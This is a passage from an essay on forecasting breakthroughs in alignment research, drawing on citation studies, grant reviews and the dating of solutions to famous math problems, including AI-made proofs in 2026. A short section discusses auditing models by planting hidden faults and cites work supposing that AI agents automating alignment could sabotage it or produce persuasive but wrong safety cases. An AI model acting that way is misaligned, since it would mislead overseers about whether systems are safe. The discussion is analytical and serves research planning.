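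TRACES found that ten years before an innovation, researchers had already done about 90% of the nonmission work behind it. The innovations took nine years on average to get from conception to demonstration. These figures come from only five cases. But if alignment is similar, undirected research that begins now will rarely be what makes a tool work in five years. A tool that works by then will mostly draw on curiosity-driven work that is already published, which a forecaster can read.

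### Surprising combinations

Polanyi thought scientists judge how original a contribution is by how much it surprises them. Shi and Evans (2019), in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, tried to measure surprise directly in about 20 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. They described each by its contents, the topics that indexers, authors or examiners had assigned to it, and by its contexts, the journals, conferences or areas of technology it cited.

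Their model places every topic in an abstract space, where topics that people have tended to combine lie close together. The expected number of papers that combine a given set of topics rises with the topics' closeness and popularity. A paper's novelty is the negative logarithm of the closeness term, so a paper that joins distant topics scores high. They built a second such space for contexts.

Most science was very predictable by this measure. Given a combination of topics that appeared in a paper the following year and a random combination, the model picked the real one 98% of the time in biomedicine, 97% in physics and 95% for patents. This is an easy test, since most random combinations of topics make no sense. But the papers the model rated least likely were the most likely to be highly cited. Nearly 50% of the biomedical papers with the most novel contents and contexts together were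 among the most cited 10% of their year. Most of these successes came from researchers who took their methods to a distant field and solved a problem there, rather than from people with varied careers or from mixed teams.

This supports the sceptics' claim that nobody can plan a breakthrough by extending current work. It is weaker evidence on whether people can date one, because the model scores how improbable a combination is and does not estimate when somebody will solve a given problem. The finding about outsiders also means that forecasters should give a higher probability to a problem being solved by a given date than to an agenda's own members solving it by then, since outsiders may solve it first. The data contain only published papers and granted patents, so they mostly leave out surprising ideas that came to nothing.

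### Discoveries made more than once

Two people often make the same breakthrough at about the same time, which would be unlikely if breakthroughs were accidents of individual curiosity. Newton and Leibniz both invented the calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton analysed 264 such cases, which he called multiples. He argued that discoveries become more or less inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated.

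Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, turned this into a model in 1963. In it, 1,000 blindfolded men each reach at random for one of 1,000 ripe apples on a tree. The number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so about 368 apples go to nobody, 368 to one man, 184 to two men and 61 to three. Merton's cases included 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three, which is close to the model's figures. On this model, more than a third of ripe discoveries are missed in any round, so ripeness makes a discovery likely soon without fixing its date.

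The fit is much worse for the largest multiples. Eleven of Merton's 264 cases had six or more discoverers, and the model predicts fewer than one. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found the same long tail of discoveries with many discoverers in three larger collections: 12,564 highly cited and disruptive papers, 1,434 multiples compiled by Dean Simonton, and 880 cases from a database of protein structures. To identify multiples among the papers, they used the disruption index, which takes the number of later papers that cite a given paper without its references, subtracts the number that cite both, and divides by the number that cite either. A high score suggests that a paper has displaced the work it built on, so Li and colleagues treat two high-scoring papers with the same most-cited reference as versions of one discovery.

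Li and colleagues conclude that the Poisson model is wrong but that Merton was right about inevitability. The long tail may arise because some discoveries are much riper than others, just as a mixture of easy and hard problems produces a heavy tail of waiting times, or because discoverers influence one another. The paper gives the double helix as an example, with Franklin and Gosling reaching it independently of Watson and Crick, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data. The new method identifies multiples by a shared reference rather than by their dates, so it is better evidence that several people would have made a discovery than that they would have made it within a few years of each other. The older lists of near-simultaneous cases are more useful for dating.

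A discovery can surprise people even when the field is ready for it. Natural selection surprised nearly everyone, yet Darwin and Wallace each had it ready to publish in 1858. The timing depended on what naturalists already knew.

A forecast is much better if the forecaster can tell whether a problem is ripe. Suppose a problem can't be solved until some missing idea or instrument arrives, and that after this the hazard rate is 20% a year. If the idea or instrument is already here, the chance of a solution within five years is 63%. If it isn't, and it arrives at a rate of 5% a year, the chance is 8%. A forecaster who thinks the two cases equally likely would estimate 36%. But most of the evidence for ripeness comes from discoveries that people have already made, and nobody keeps a list of problems that looked ripe and then stayed unsolved for 50 years. Li and colleagues add that funding, infrastructure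 and collaboration affect when a breakthrough happens, even if it was bound to happen at some point.

### The argument over theories of change

Alignment researchers had a version of this dispute in December 2025, after Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why their interpretability team had moved to more practical work. They advised researchers to start from a theory of change, an account of how the work would help.

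Ngo replied that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He made a version of the claim that he called provocative, that identifying a theory of change in advance is nearly impossible for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world, then trying before they had the theories, and then considering only plans that might work within ten years.

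Newton's case only partly supports this view. Nobody in 1684 could have listed the uses of mechanics. But that January, Christopher Wren offered Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley a book worth 40 shillings if either could show within two months that an inverse-square force accounts for the motions of the planets. Neither did. Halley took the question to Newton that summer, and Newton sent him a proof in November. Several people knew what the problem was and thought a solution was close, and they were wrong by less than a year. If payoff means that a result serves its intended purpose, Newton's was fairly predictable in 1684, though its later consequences were not. An alignment agenda differs because its purpose is a practical consequence, that some future AI system behaves well, and it has to be useful by a deadline, which Newton's theory did not.

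David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, answered the same post with a story about Galileo in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). In his telling, the glassmakers of Venice were doing practical work in 1600, turning fine glass into spectacles. A Dutch spectacle-maker, Hans Lipperhey, applied for a patent on a spyglass in October 1608. Galileo heard of it the next year, improved the magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold, and showed the Venetian Senate ships 50 miles out at sea. The senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the instrument at the sky, where it had no such practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

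A commenter objected that this made Galileo sound idly curious, when he had long struggled with the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help. Bau agreed and edited the essay to mention Copernicus. The timing also suggests ripeness. Another Dutchman, Jacob Metius, applied for a patent on a similar device within weeks of Lipperhey, and the Englishman Thomas Harriot drew the moon through a telescope some months before Galileo did. Someone who knew in 1609 that telescope magnification was rising quickly could reasonably have expected astronomical discoveries soon, though no one could have predicted four moons around Jupiter.

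Nanda and colleagues concede the point about heavy tails and accept that some part of the field should explore without direction, though their own team disagrees about how much. But they argue that curiosity-driven work appeals to the kind of people who enter the field, so there is probably already too much of it relative to its value, and the next researcher to choose a project should move towards practical work. They find it hard to tell whether the most ambitious kind of interpretability is overcrowded. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply published the same month, maintains that the attempt to understand networks fully is still making progress, with simpler and more faithful accounts of the circuits inside them.

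They also recommend that explorers set a period in advance, ideally about two weeks, and spend it freely following their curiosity. When it ends, explorers should look for a concrete task on which the new insight helps, even one that nobody thought of beforehand. Those who find none may extend the period once, and inherently slower research gets longer periods. They argue that it is easier to persevere with great ideas than to know which ideas are great.

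Suppose half of all research threads are quick, showing their first result after four weeks on average, and half are slow, taking five years on average, and that both have constant hazard rates. After two weeks without a result, the chance that a thread is quick has fallen from 50% to 38%, and after eight weeks it is 12%. An early check-in therefore gives weak evidence about whether the thread is quick, and a later one gives fairly good evidence. Neither shows whether a slow thread is worthless or will lead to something as important as the theory of evolution. The rule is sensible for someone who needs results soon, but anyone who follows it will reliably discard the kind of work that Ngo wants to protect. Nanda and colleagues describe one group that doesn't use it, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which mostly follows its curiosity and uses concrete tasks as a final check. Nanda and colleagues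 think the team's success justifies this, but they doubt that many of their readers are in the same position.

Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, disagreed with Ngo more fundamentally. He thinks the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so anyone who believes incremental work could be enough should generally lean towards it. Ngo replied that engineering fixes problems as they come up, whereas science might explain something basic about intelligence and would let people know in advance that a solution works. Shah then restated his claim in terms of engineering in this broad sense, which he said includes much of what people normally call science.

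Shah gave no figures for "the vast majority". Hindsight's 91% supports him and TRACES's 70% supports Ngo, for the same reasons that the two studies disagree. Shah and Ngo could also both be right, since most steps can be incremental while a few unplanned ones supply most of the value. For planning, the important question is whether AI safety needs one of those few. If it does, the relevant wait is the long one between Maxwell and Hertz, but if good engineering is enough, the wait is more like the eight years between Hertz and Marconi.

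In a sequel, also called *What just happened?*, Ngo adds a different objection: theories of change are too easy to invent. The future could go in so many ways that a researcher with money, prestige or a strong wish to matter can always find a scenario in which their preferred work is crucial. Payoff forecasts would then be worse than noise, because they would be biased towards whatever the forecaster already wanted to do. Ngo suggests favouring directions that seem likely to reward deep investigation, but that is also a forecast, with no date and no easier to check. When a critic under Ngo's retrospective argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, someone asked in reply whether people before Newton or Darwin would have said the same about motion or life, and added that it is hard to tell a messy subject from one that nobody yet understands. That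 is true, but Newton and Darwin are famous because their subjects turned out to be simple underneath, and the person replying concedes that not every field has been like theirs. A forecaster who can't tell which kind of subject agency is should leave a substantial probability that the theory never comes.

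## Can contemporaries recognise a breakthrough when it happens?

Even if researchers do find a theory of agency, their colleagues may not notice, or may argue for years about whether it is the theory they wanted. If a result's importance becomes clear only decades later, nobody can score a forecast in time to improve the next one. Sceptics also suspect that there is no date to predict until historians choose one. If historians decide in 2060 that the decisive step came in 2027, there was no settled date for a forecaster to predict in 2026.

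### Papers that waited for decades

Delayed recognition happens when a field sees a result's importance only long after publication. Citation researchers call such a paper a sleeping beauty. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) looked for them among 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences and 384,649 from the journals of the American Physical Society, spanning more than a century.

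Earlier searches relied on arbitrary cut-offs, such as a minimum number of quiet years. Ke and colleagues instead draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year. For each year up to the peak, they take the gap between the line and the actual count and divide it by the actual count (or by 1 if the count is zero). The sum of these numbers is the paper's beauty coefficient. A paper whose citations rise in a straight line scores 0. A paper with no citations until it peaks at 100 in year 10 scores 450. If the same peak comes in year 20, the score is 950.

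In Ke and colleagues' study of delayed recognition, citations of the 15 highest-scoring papers took off between 46 and 101 years after publication, with a median of 67. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, a way of summarising many variables with a few, took off in 2002. Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between such papers and ordinary ones, and concluded that delayed recognition is far from exceptional.

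That conclusion needs care, because a continuous range can still contain very few extreme cases. The top 1% of papers starts at a coefficient of about 33, and a paper would qualify if it had no citations until year 8 and ten in that year. Eugene Garfield, who founded the main citation index and introduced the term "delayed recognition" in 1980, came to doubt that the phenomenon mattered much. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) reports that in 2004 he and Wolfgang Glänzel analysed about half a million papers from 1980 and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

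Citations can also lag far behind use. Harold Hotelling developed and named principal component analysis in 1933, and researchers used it routinely long before 2002, mostly without citing Pearson. A paper's citations may rise simply because its field grows. Bornmann gives the example of Shockley and Queisser's 1961 paper on the maximum efficiency of solar cells, whose citations grew roughly in step with solar cell research. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest beauty coefficients, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines, so many of them may have drawn little attention until researchers in another field needed them.

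How long recognition takes depends on who is doing the recognising. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) measured the delay for about 853,000 papers, once using citations from other papers and once using citations from patents. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.09.

The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen is a famous sleeping beauty with several possible payoff dates, or none, depending on what counts as payoff. It argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. In 1964 John Bell worked out how to test an assumption behind that argument, and experiments from the 1970s onwards gave evidence against it. Scientists now value the paper mainly for its early description of entanglement, a link between distant particles. Artur Ekert proposed using entanglement for cryptography in 1991, and the paper's citations took off in 1994. If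 payoff means use for the intended purpose, the paper never paid off. A forecast in 1935 only that it would "turn out to be important" could not have been judged right or wrong on any particular date.

Unusual work that succeeds typically seems to take years rather than decades to be recognised, though even three years is a long time for someone who expects transformative AI in two. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied papers that cited combinations of journals nobody had cited together before. Social Science Space reports that the most novel papers had 40% higher odds of reaching the most-cited 1% of their field and year. According to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, these papers were less likely than others to be top-cited when citations were counted for three years or less after publication, but more likely from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers needed at least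 nine years.

### Judging research before anyone does it

To predict which research will pay off, people must recognise important work before it exists. The best evidence on whether experts can do this comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Panels of scientists score each application from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), and the NIH mostly funds applications in order of score until the money runs out.

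In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined 137,215 project grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and related patents. They compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, adjusting for the applicant's publications, career stage, earlier grants and institution. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse, about 10 points, had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. They also had 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%, so the panels seem to have had some sense of which projects might produce exceptional work. The economist Lars Lefgren comments in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

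*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants that had scored 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations, and 17% of the grants with a perfect score of 0 produced no citations. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of the grants, it would have funded 58% of those that turned out to be in the more-cited half. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best 20% of applications and choose among them by lottery.

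They also measured how well the panels ranked grants. Given one random grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the panels gave the more-cited grant the better score 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Fang and colleagues object that Li and Agha included many grants with scores that would not be competitive today. Restricting the range of scores usually weakens a correlation, but it made little difference here. Before any adjustments, Li and Agha found 5.3 fewer citations for each point by which a score was worse. The standard deviations were 10.2 points and 574 citations, which implies that scores accounted for about 0.9% of the variation in citations over the whole range, compared with 0.8% in the narrower range. Among grants that scored 15 or better, the relationship was steeper, at 2.9% fewer citations per point compared with 1.6% for all grants.

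The two papers disagree mostly because they use the same data to answer different questions. In Fang and colleagues' sample, a grant that scored 0 would be expected to receive nearly 200 more citations than one that scored 20, which is a lot when half the grants got fewer than 128. But grants with the same score typically differed by several hundred citations. The panels' skill is therefore clear in an average over thousands of grants, even though their scores are little better than chance for choosing between two. A funder with hundreds of projects could benefit from such weak foresight, but a researcher choosing one agenda would gain very little.

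Neither analysis covers rejected applications, so the panels may be better at weeding out bad proposals than these numbers suggest. The panels were also judging scientific merit and did not have to say when a project would succeed.

### Judging a paper from its first years

Forecasting is easier once a result exists and people have begun to react to it. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, built a model of citations from three influences. Papers with many citations attract more, every paper's novelty fades, and papers differ in "fitness", meaning how strongly the community responds to them. The model gives the total number of citations after t years as

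c(t) = m(e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and m is a constant that they set to 30. The other three numbers vary from paper to paper: λ is its fitness, μ governs how soon its citations peak, and σ how slowly they fade. Over time the total approaches m(e^λ − 1), so a paper with a fitness of 1 ends up with about 52 citations however quickly they come.

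Wang and colleagues fitted the model to the first five years of citations for papers published in *Physical Review* journals in the 1960s. For 93.5% of the papers, the citation total 25 years later fell within the range the model predicted. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (2015) also forecasts a range, aiming for an accurate probability distribution because nobody can expect to predict the exact count.

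Wang, Mei and Hicks tried to replicate the result in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014). They found very large errors for about 15% of papers, and using a paper's early citations as the forecast worked better. The original team replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that the errors came from overfitting, which standard methods prevent, and that the model beat the simple forecast with or without those methods.

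In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) fitted several models to the first ten years of citations for 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968, then checked the forecasts at 50 years. For the 36% of papers whose citations came mostly at the start, the best forecast was that they would get no more. For the rest, the model of Wang and colleagues did best. Its worst results were for 374 papers whose citations kept accelerating for about 20 years, where its average error was about 40%. These papers each had about a 60% chance of being among the most-cited tenth of the sample, but after two years their citations looked no different from those of other papers.

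This is the strongest evidence for the sceptics, and Wang and colleagues agree that discoveries with exceptional long-term impact are the hardest to recognise from early citations. But every paper in Reia and Fontanari's sample had at least ten citations in its first five years, and only about a fifth of papers in those journals had that many. Physicists had noticed the future classics and found them useful, though they could not tell which papers would become classics. Someone forecasting payoff usually needs only to recognise that work is useful.

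Experts also seem to learn more from reading a finished paper than from reading a proposal. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between reviewers' judgements and later citations for AI papers that were published after an initial rejection. A language model trained on citation outcomes reached 0.78. The study concentrates on the 1,000 most-cited papers and does not adjust for differences between subfields, so its results may not hold for AI research in general.

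### Scoring a forecast without an agreed end point

Delayed recognition can make a good forecaster look bad. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many agendas a 30% chance of paying off within five years, and 30% of them do, at times spread evenly over the period. If people take another four years on average to recognise each payoff, with the chance of recognition staying constant over time, they will have recognised payoffs from only 13% of the agendas by the end of the fifth year. They will conclude that the forecaster is badly overconfident. By the end of the tenth year the figure will be 25%, but by then the forecaster may have wrongly concluded that the forecasts were too high.

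Observers can also disagree about whether a paper's recognition was delayed. Mir and Ausloos asked whether Garfield's 1980 paper on delayed recognition had itself suffered from it. Other researchers cited it only ten times in 25 years, and its citations picked up in 2007. It counts as a "sleeping beauty" under the criteria of Anthony van Raan, who coined the term in 2004 and excludes self-citations. It doesn't count under Garfield's own criteria, which include self-citations, because he had cited the paper 16 times by 1990.

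Another difficulty, according to Bornmann, is that credit for an important discovery often goes to the person who connects the necessary pieces rather than to those who supplied a crucial result or theory. An alignment agenda could supply one of those pieces and still be remembered as a failure.

Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by naming an event and a judge in advance, and by forecasting when people will start using a result instead of when it will first exist. The date of first use also matters more to anyone with a deadline, because a safety method can't protect anyone until someone recognises it. Such a forecast includes the delay before recognition and can be scored on the day it falls due.

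### Results with a test and results without one

Some alignment results are easy to recognise. If an agenda aims to find hidden faults in AI models, one team can plant faults in a model, and a second team that doesn't know what they are can use its method to look for them. Researchers from rival schools would have to accept the count of faults found. They could also check a mathematical proof without agreeing on why it matters.

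A conceptual result, such as a definition of what it means for a system to have a goal, may have no comparable test. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that alignment work is easiest to evaluate when people can check it by experiment or formal methods, and he calls the rest "conceptual alignment research".

Without a test, people may also think a breakthrough has happened when it hasn't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider plans to have AI agents do much of the work of aligning superintelligence. They argue that alignment involves many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. So even agents that weren't trying to sabotage the work could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a system is safe.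 If people accepted that case, a forecaster who had predicted success by then would be scored as right. Citation studies can't detect this kind of error, because they measure attention, which persuasive mistakes also attract.

A test only partly solves the problem. Planted faults may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones. The test gives a clear date for one achievement, but the payoff people care about may come later or never. Still, forecasters can find out within months whether they were right about the test, and so build a track record.

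Conceptual work can sometimes become testable, as Franklin's theory of electricity did with the Leyden jar. A theory of agency might similarly win support if it predicted better than its rivals which training methods would give a model goals its developers did not intend.

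## How well did mathematicians and forecasters date the solution of famous problems?

Mathematics is probably the fairest field for testing whether anyone can predict when a breakthrough will come. Mathematicians state their problems exactly, agree on what would count as a solution, and can check a proof line by line. The dates of the solutions are on record, as are many forecasts.

The date of a solution can still be uncertain by a year or two. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but it had a flaw, which he repaired in 1994 with his former student Richard Taylor. The correction came out in 1995. This uncertainty is small compared with the decades that some scientific papers waited for recognition.

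Mathematics is not preparadigmatic. Number theorists shared methods and standards of proof long before they solved their most famous problems, so forecasting should be easier for them than for alignment researchers. If forecasters did badly in mathematics, nobody should expect them to predict when a theory of agency will arrive, but if they did well, we would learn much less about alignment.

### Hilbert's three predictions

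In about 1920 David Hilbert, a leading mathematician, gave a lecture on number theory in Göttingen in which he used three problems as examples of ones that look simple but are extremely hard. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it implies that the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a known estimate. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy x^n + y^n = z^n for any whole number n greater than 2. The third problem was to prove that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

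| Problem | Hilbert's forecast | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Very hopeful of living to see it (he died in 1943) | 2026 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Perhaps in the lifetime of his youngest listeners | 1994 |
| Transcendence of 2^√2 | Not in the lifetime of anyone present | About 1930 |

The true order was the reverse. In 1929 a young Russian, Aleksandr Gelfond, proved a closely related result. Carl Ludwig Siegel, who had heard the lecture as a student, soon extended Gelfond's method to 2^√2, but he refused to publish because he was sure Gelfond would find the proof too. Rodion Kuzmin published a proof in 1930. In 1934 Gelfond and Theodor Schneider, a student of Siegel's, independently solved the general problem, which was the seventh on Hilbert's 1900 list.

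The solution dates are firm, but Hilbert's words come from Siegel's memory. Constance Reid told the story in her 1970 biography of Hilbert, half a century after the lecture. Cosgrave's *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider* quotes her account, in which Siegel came to Göttingen in 1919 and later reminded Hilbert of what he had said "in his 1920 lecture". People have surely retold the story because the reversal is so neat. A random ranking of three problems is exactly backwards one time in six, so the story is weak evidence about how well mathematicians rank problems. The Fermat forecast was also rather good, since a listener aged 18 in 1920 would have been 92 when Wiles repaired his proof.

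Hilbert was hopeful about Riemann because there had been much recent progress on it, and pessimistic about Fermat because it seemed to need entirely new methods. A century later, that progress still hasn't led to a proof of Riemann, but the new methods needed for 2^√2 arrived within ten years.

Recent progress was a better guide in 1989, when the computer scientist Bill Gasarch asked the number theorist Larry Washington when Fermat's Last Theorem would be proved. Washington said within ten years, and the proof came four years later. Ken Ribet had shown in 1986 that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, so people in the field knew what remained to prove. Asked about the Riemann hypothesis, Washington answered, "In your lifetime but not in mine." He is about ten years older than Gasarch, and both seemed to be in good health. Gasarch tells the story in Computational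 Complexity's *Problem X won't be solved in MY lifetime* (2022).

Gasarch also passes on a rule from someone who answered his poll about P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The rule is never to put more than 1/ln(x) confidence in a prediction about x years from now, which allows 43% at ten years and 22% at a hundred. (A reader pointed out that it allows more than 100% for anything less than e years away.)

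### How fast conjectures used to fall

One expert's hits and misses are too few to measure accuracy reliably. AI Impacts, a research group, tried to get a base rate from a larger sample. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, in 2014 and again in 2020, with the dates they were posed and resolved.

Many of these conjectures were still open, and leaving them out would make problems look easier than they are. The group used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. At each age when a conjecture was solved, the method lowers the estimated share still unsolved. If 50 conjectures were still open at age 80 and one was solved at that age, the share drops by a fiftieth of its value. An open conjecture that is 30 years old is counted for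 its first 30 years and then leaves the calculation, so nobody has to guess when it will be solved.

The resulting curve closely follows an exponential, as the constant-hazard model predicts. Its half-life is 117 years, which implies a hazard rate of about 0.6% a year, not far from the 1% a year that Hisano and Sornette's data could not rule out.

Bergal lists several biases, which affect the half-life estimate in different directions. People may remember an old conjecture better if someone solved it, which would make the estimate too short. It would be too long if conjectures are more famous because they went unsolved for a long time, as some may be. She also warns that the last hundred years of the curve contain few data points.

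The Millennium Prize Problems offer a rough check because the Clay Mathematics Institute fixed the list of seven in advance, in May 2000. At a rate of 0.6% a year, about one of the seven should have been solved by the end of August 2026. One had been, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003.

### The wave of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Gasarch suggested at the time that such results might stay rare, since this one was a counterexample and used known mathematics. By the start of August OpenAI had solutions to ten more problems. Willison (2026) reports that none of the ten had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI said each cost less than $2,000, but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving.

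On 1 September Gasarch told his co-blogger Lance Fortnow that he would post about AI and mathematics once AI solved a Millennium problem. Fortnow said that might not happen for a while, and Gasarch agreed. On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) admits that the suggestion he made in May "did not age well".

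Two weeks later the mathematician Antonio Auffinger wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that none of us can predict where we will be in two years, or even three months. He was right about the three months. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

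In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. That is over 100 times the 0.3 solutions per 100 problems that the AI Impacts curve implies over that length of time. At the curve's rate, 32 solutions would have taken about 65 years.

AI Impacts took its conjectures from Wikipedia, while Binder ranked problems by how often papers mention them. Problems that mathematicians are busy discussing may be closer to a solution than the average famous conjecture. But even within Binder's sample, the wave was about 70 times faster than the earlier rate. Its 32 solutions outnumber all those from 1992 to 2025 combined, so there were at most 31 in those 34 years, or slightly fewer than one a year. The AI Impacts curve would have predicted about 18 over the same period, so until 2025 it was the right order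 of magnitude.

Even without AI, the solution rate depends a good deal on which problems are counted. Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems that Erdős posed, many of them obscure, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 changed from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. That is about 33 every six months on a list of roughly a thousand, or ten times the rate of the curve. Some of the proofs were already years old. A forecaster who took a base rate from the wrong list could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten, but not by a factor of 100.

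A large number of solutions could also hide a much larger number of failures. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's 372 October results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of them as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. It withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14. The full solutions still amount to about ten years' worth at the old rate, and the typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so Gasarch's guess that AI would mostly find those was also wrong.

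The constant-hazard model assumes that solving one problem has no bearing on when others are solved. That assumption fails when one system attempts thousands of problems at once. Someone who had made 100 separate forecasts from the old base rate would have been wrong about many of them in the same few months and for the same reason.

### What forecasters expected of the Riemann hypothesis

On Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, the central estimate for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 2035 days before Alpöge's announcement (Häggström 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*; Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mowshowitz adds that the estimate was in the 2040s as recently as July. He notes that many forecasters don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere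 near 2026.

In November 2025, the site's page for isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) also displayed a related question, on which the median date of 21 forecasters for the Riemann hypothesis was even later, December 2059. If the two questions are comparable, the forecast moved 24 years closer in one year and was still nine years late. Terence Tao, one of the most eminent living mathematicians, did no better. Häggström reports that Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof.

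One of the October papers had given a warning by proving a "quasi-Riemann" result. The zeros whose position is in doubt all have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. Until October, nobody could rule out zeros in more than a thin sliver at the edges of this strip. The new paper ruled out zeros with real part above 7/8. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues quote another mathematician, Frank Calegari, who described it as a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis.

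Hilbert had also seen recent progress on Riemann, and it led him to expect a proof a century too early. This time the full proof followed in six weeks. Alpöge writes that as a student he had planned to work on the problem "in decades", and his account of the proof's development runs from another OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November. Like Polanyi and Russell in January 1945, people outside Anthropic did not know what those closest to the work already knew. In August, after Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and quickly turned to an easier question, Scientific American judged the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

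Mowshowitz also reproduces an answer from Claude, with a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and a description of any figure above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. The old base rate gives almost the same number.

| Basis for the forecast | Chance of a proof within 40 days |
|---|---|
| Claude's answer | 0.05% |
| AI Impacts curve, half-life of 117 years | 0.06% |
| Constant hazard rate with a median in mid-2035 | 0.9% |
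| Rate of the 2026 wave, 32 of 100 problems in six months | 8% |

Claude's figure would have been sensible in most of the previous 160 years. It later decided that its biggest error was ignoring the suggestion in the question that a proof might already exist. The crowd's forecast of 2035 allowed for faster progress than the curve did, but still put the chance about nine times lower than the wave's rate implied.

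One surprise can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, because events with a 1% chance do happen, but forecasts on related questions were also poor and sometimes moved the wrong way. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) collects forecasts of when AI will settle a Millennium problem on its own and have the result published in a journal. In January 2025 the median forecast was December 2033, with a 39% chance of a date before 2030. The median moved to August 2035 by August 2025, and in June 2026 it was December 2035, with a 27% chance of a date before 2030. The Navier–Stokes problem was solved three months later. Fewer than 20 people had answered at any of these times, and the journal requirement pushes the date back somewhat, but it did not change while AI improved.

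A larger group did better on a simpler question. Early in 2025, 182 forecasters gave a 58% chance in Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* That implies a median date before 2028, but in November the 61 people who answered a question about when the next problem would be solved had a median of September 2031. Traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* were also less pessimistic than the mathematicians. The market was tiny, but its probability of a proof moved in the right direction, from 14% in October 2025 to 25% in February 2026, with most of the 25% on a collaboration between people and AI.

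Some individuals did better still. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts that someone at a dinner the night before the announcement asked him whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. A reader commenting on the post claims to have won a one-penny bet that the hypothesis would be resolved by the end of 2027. With enough people guessing, somebody will be right, so judging whether this was skill would require seeing the reader's other forecasts.

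### Daniel Litt changes his mind

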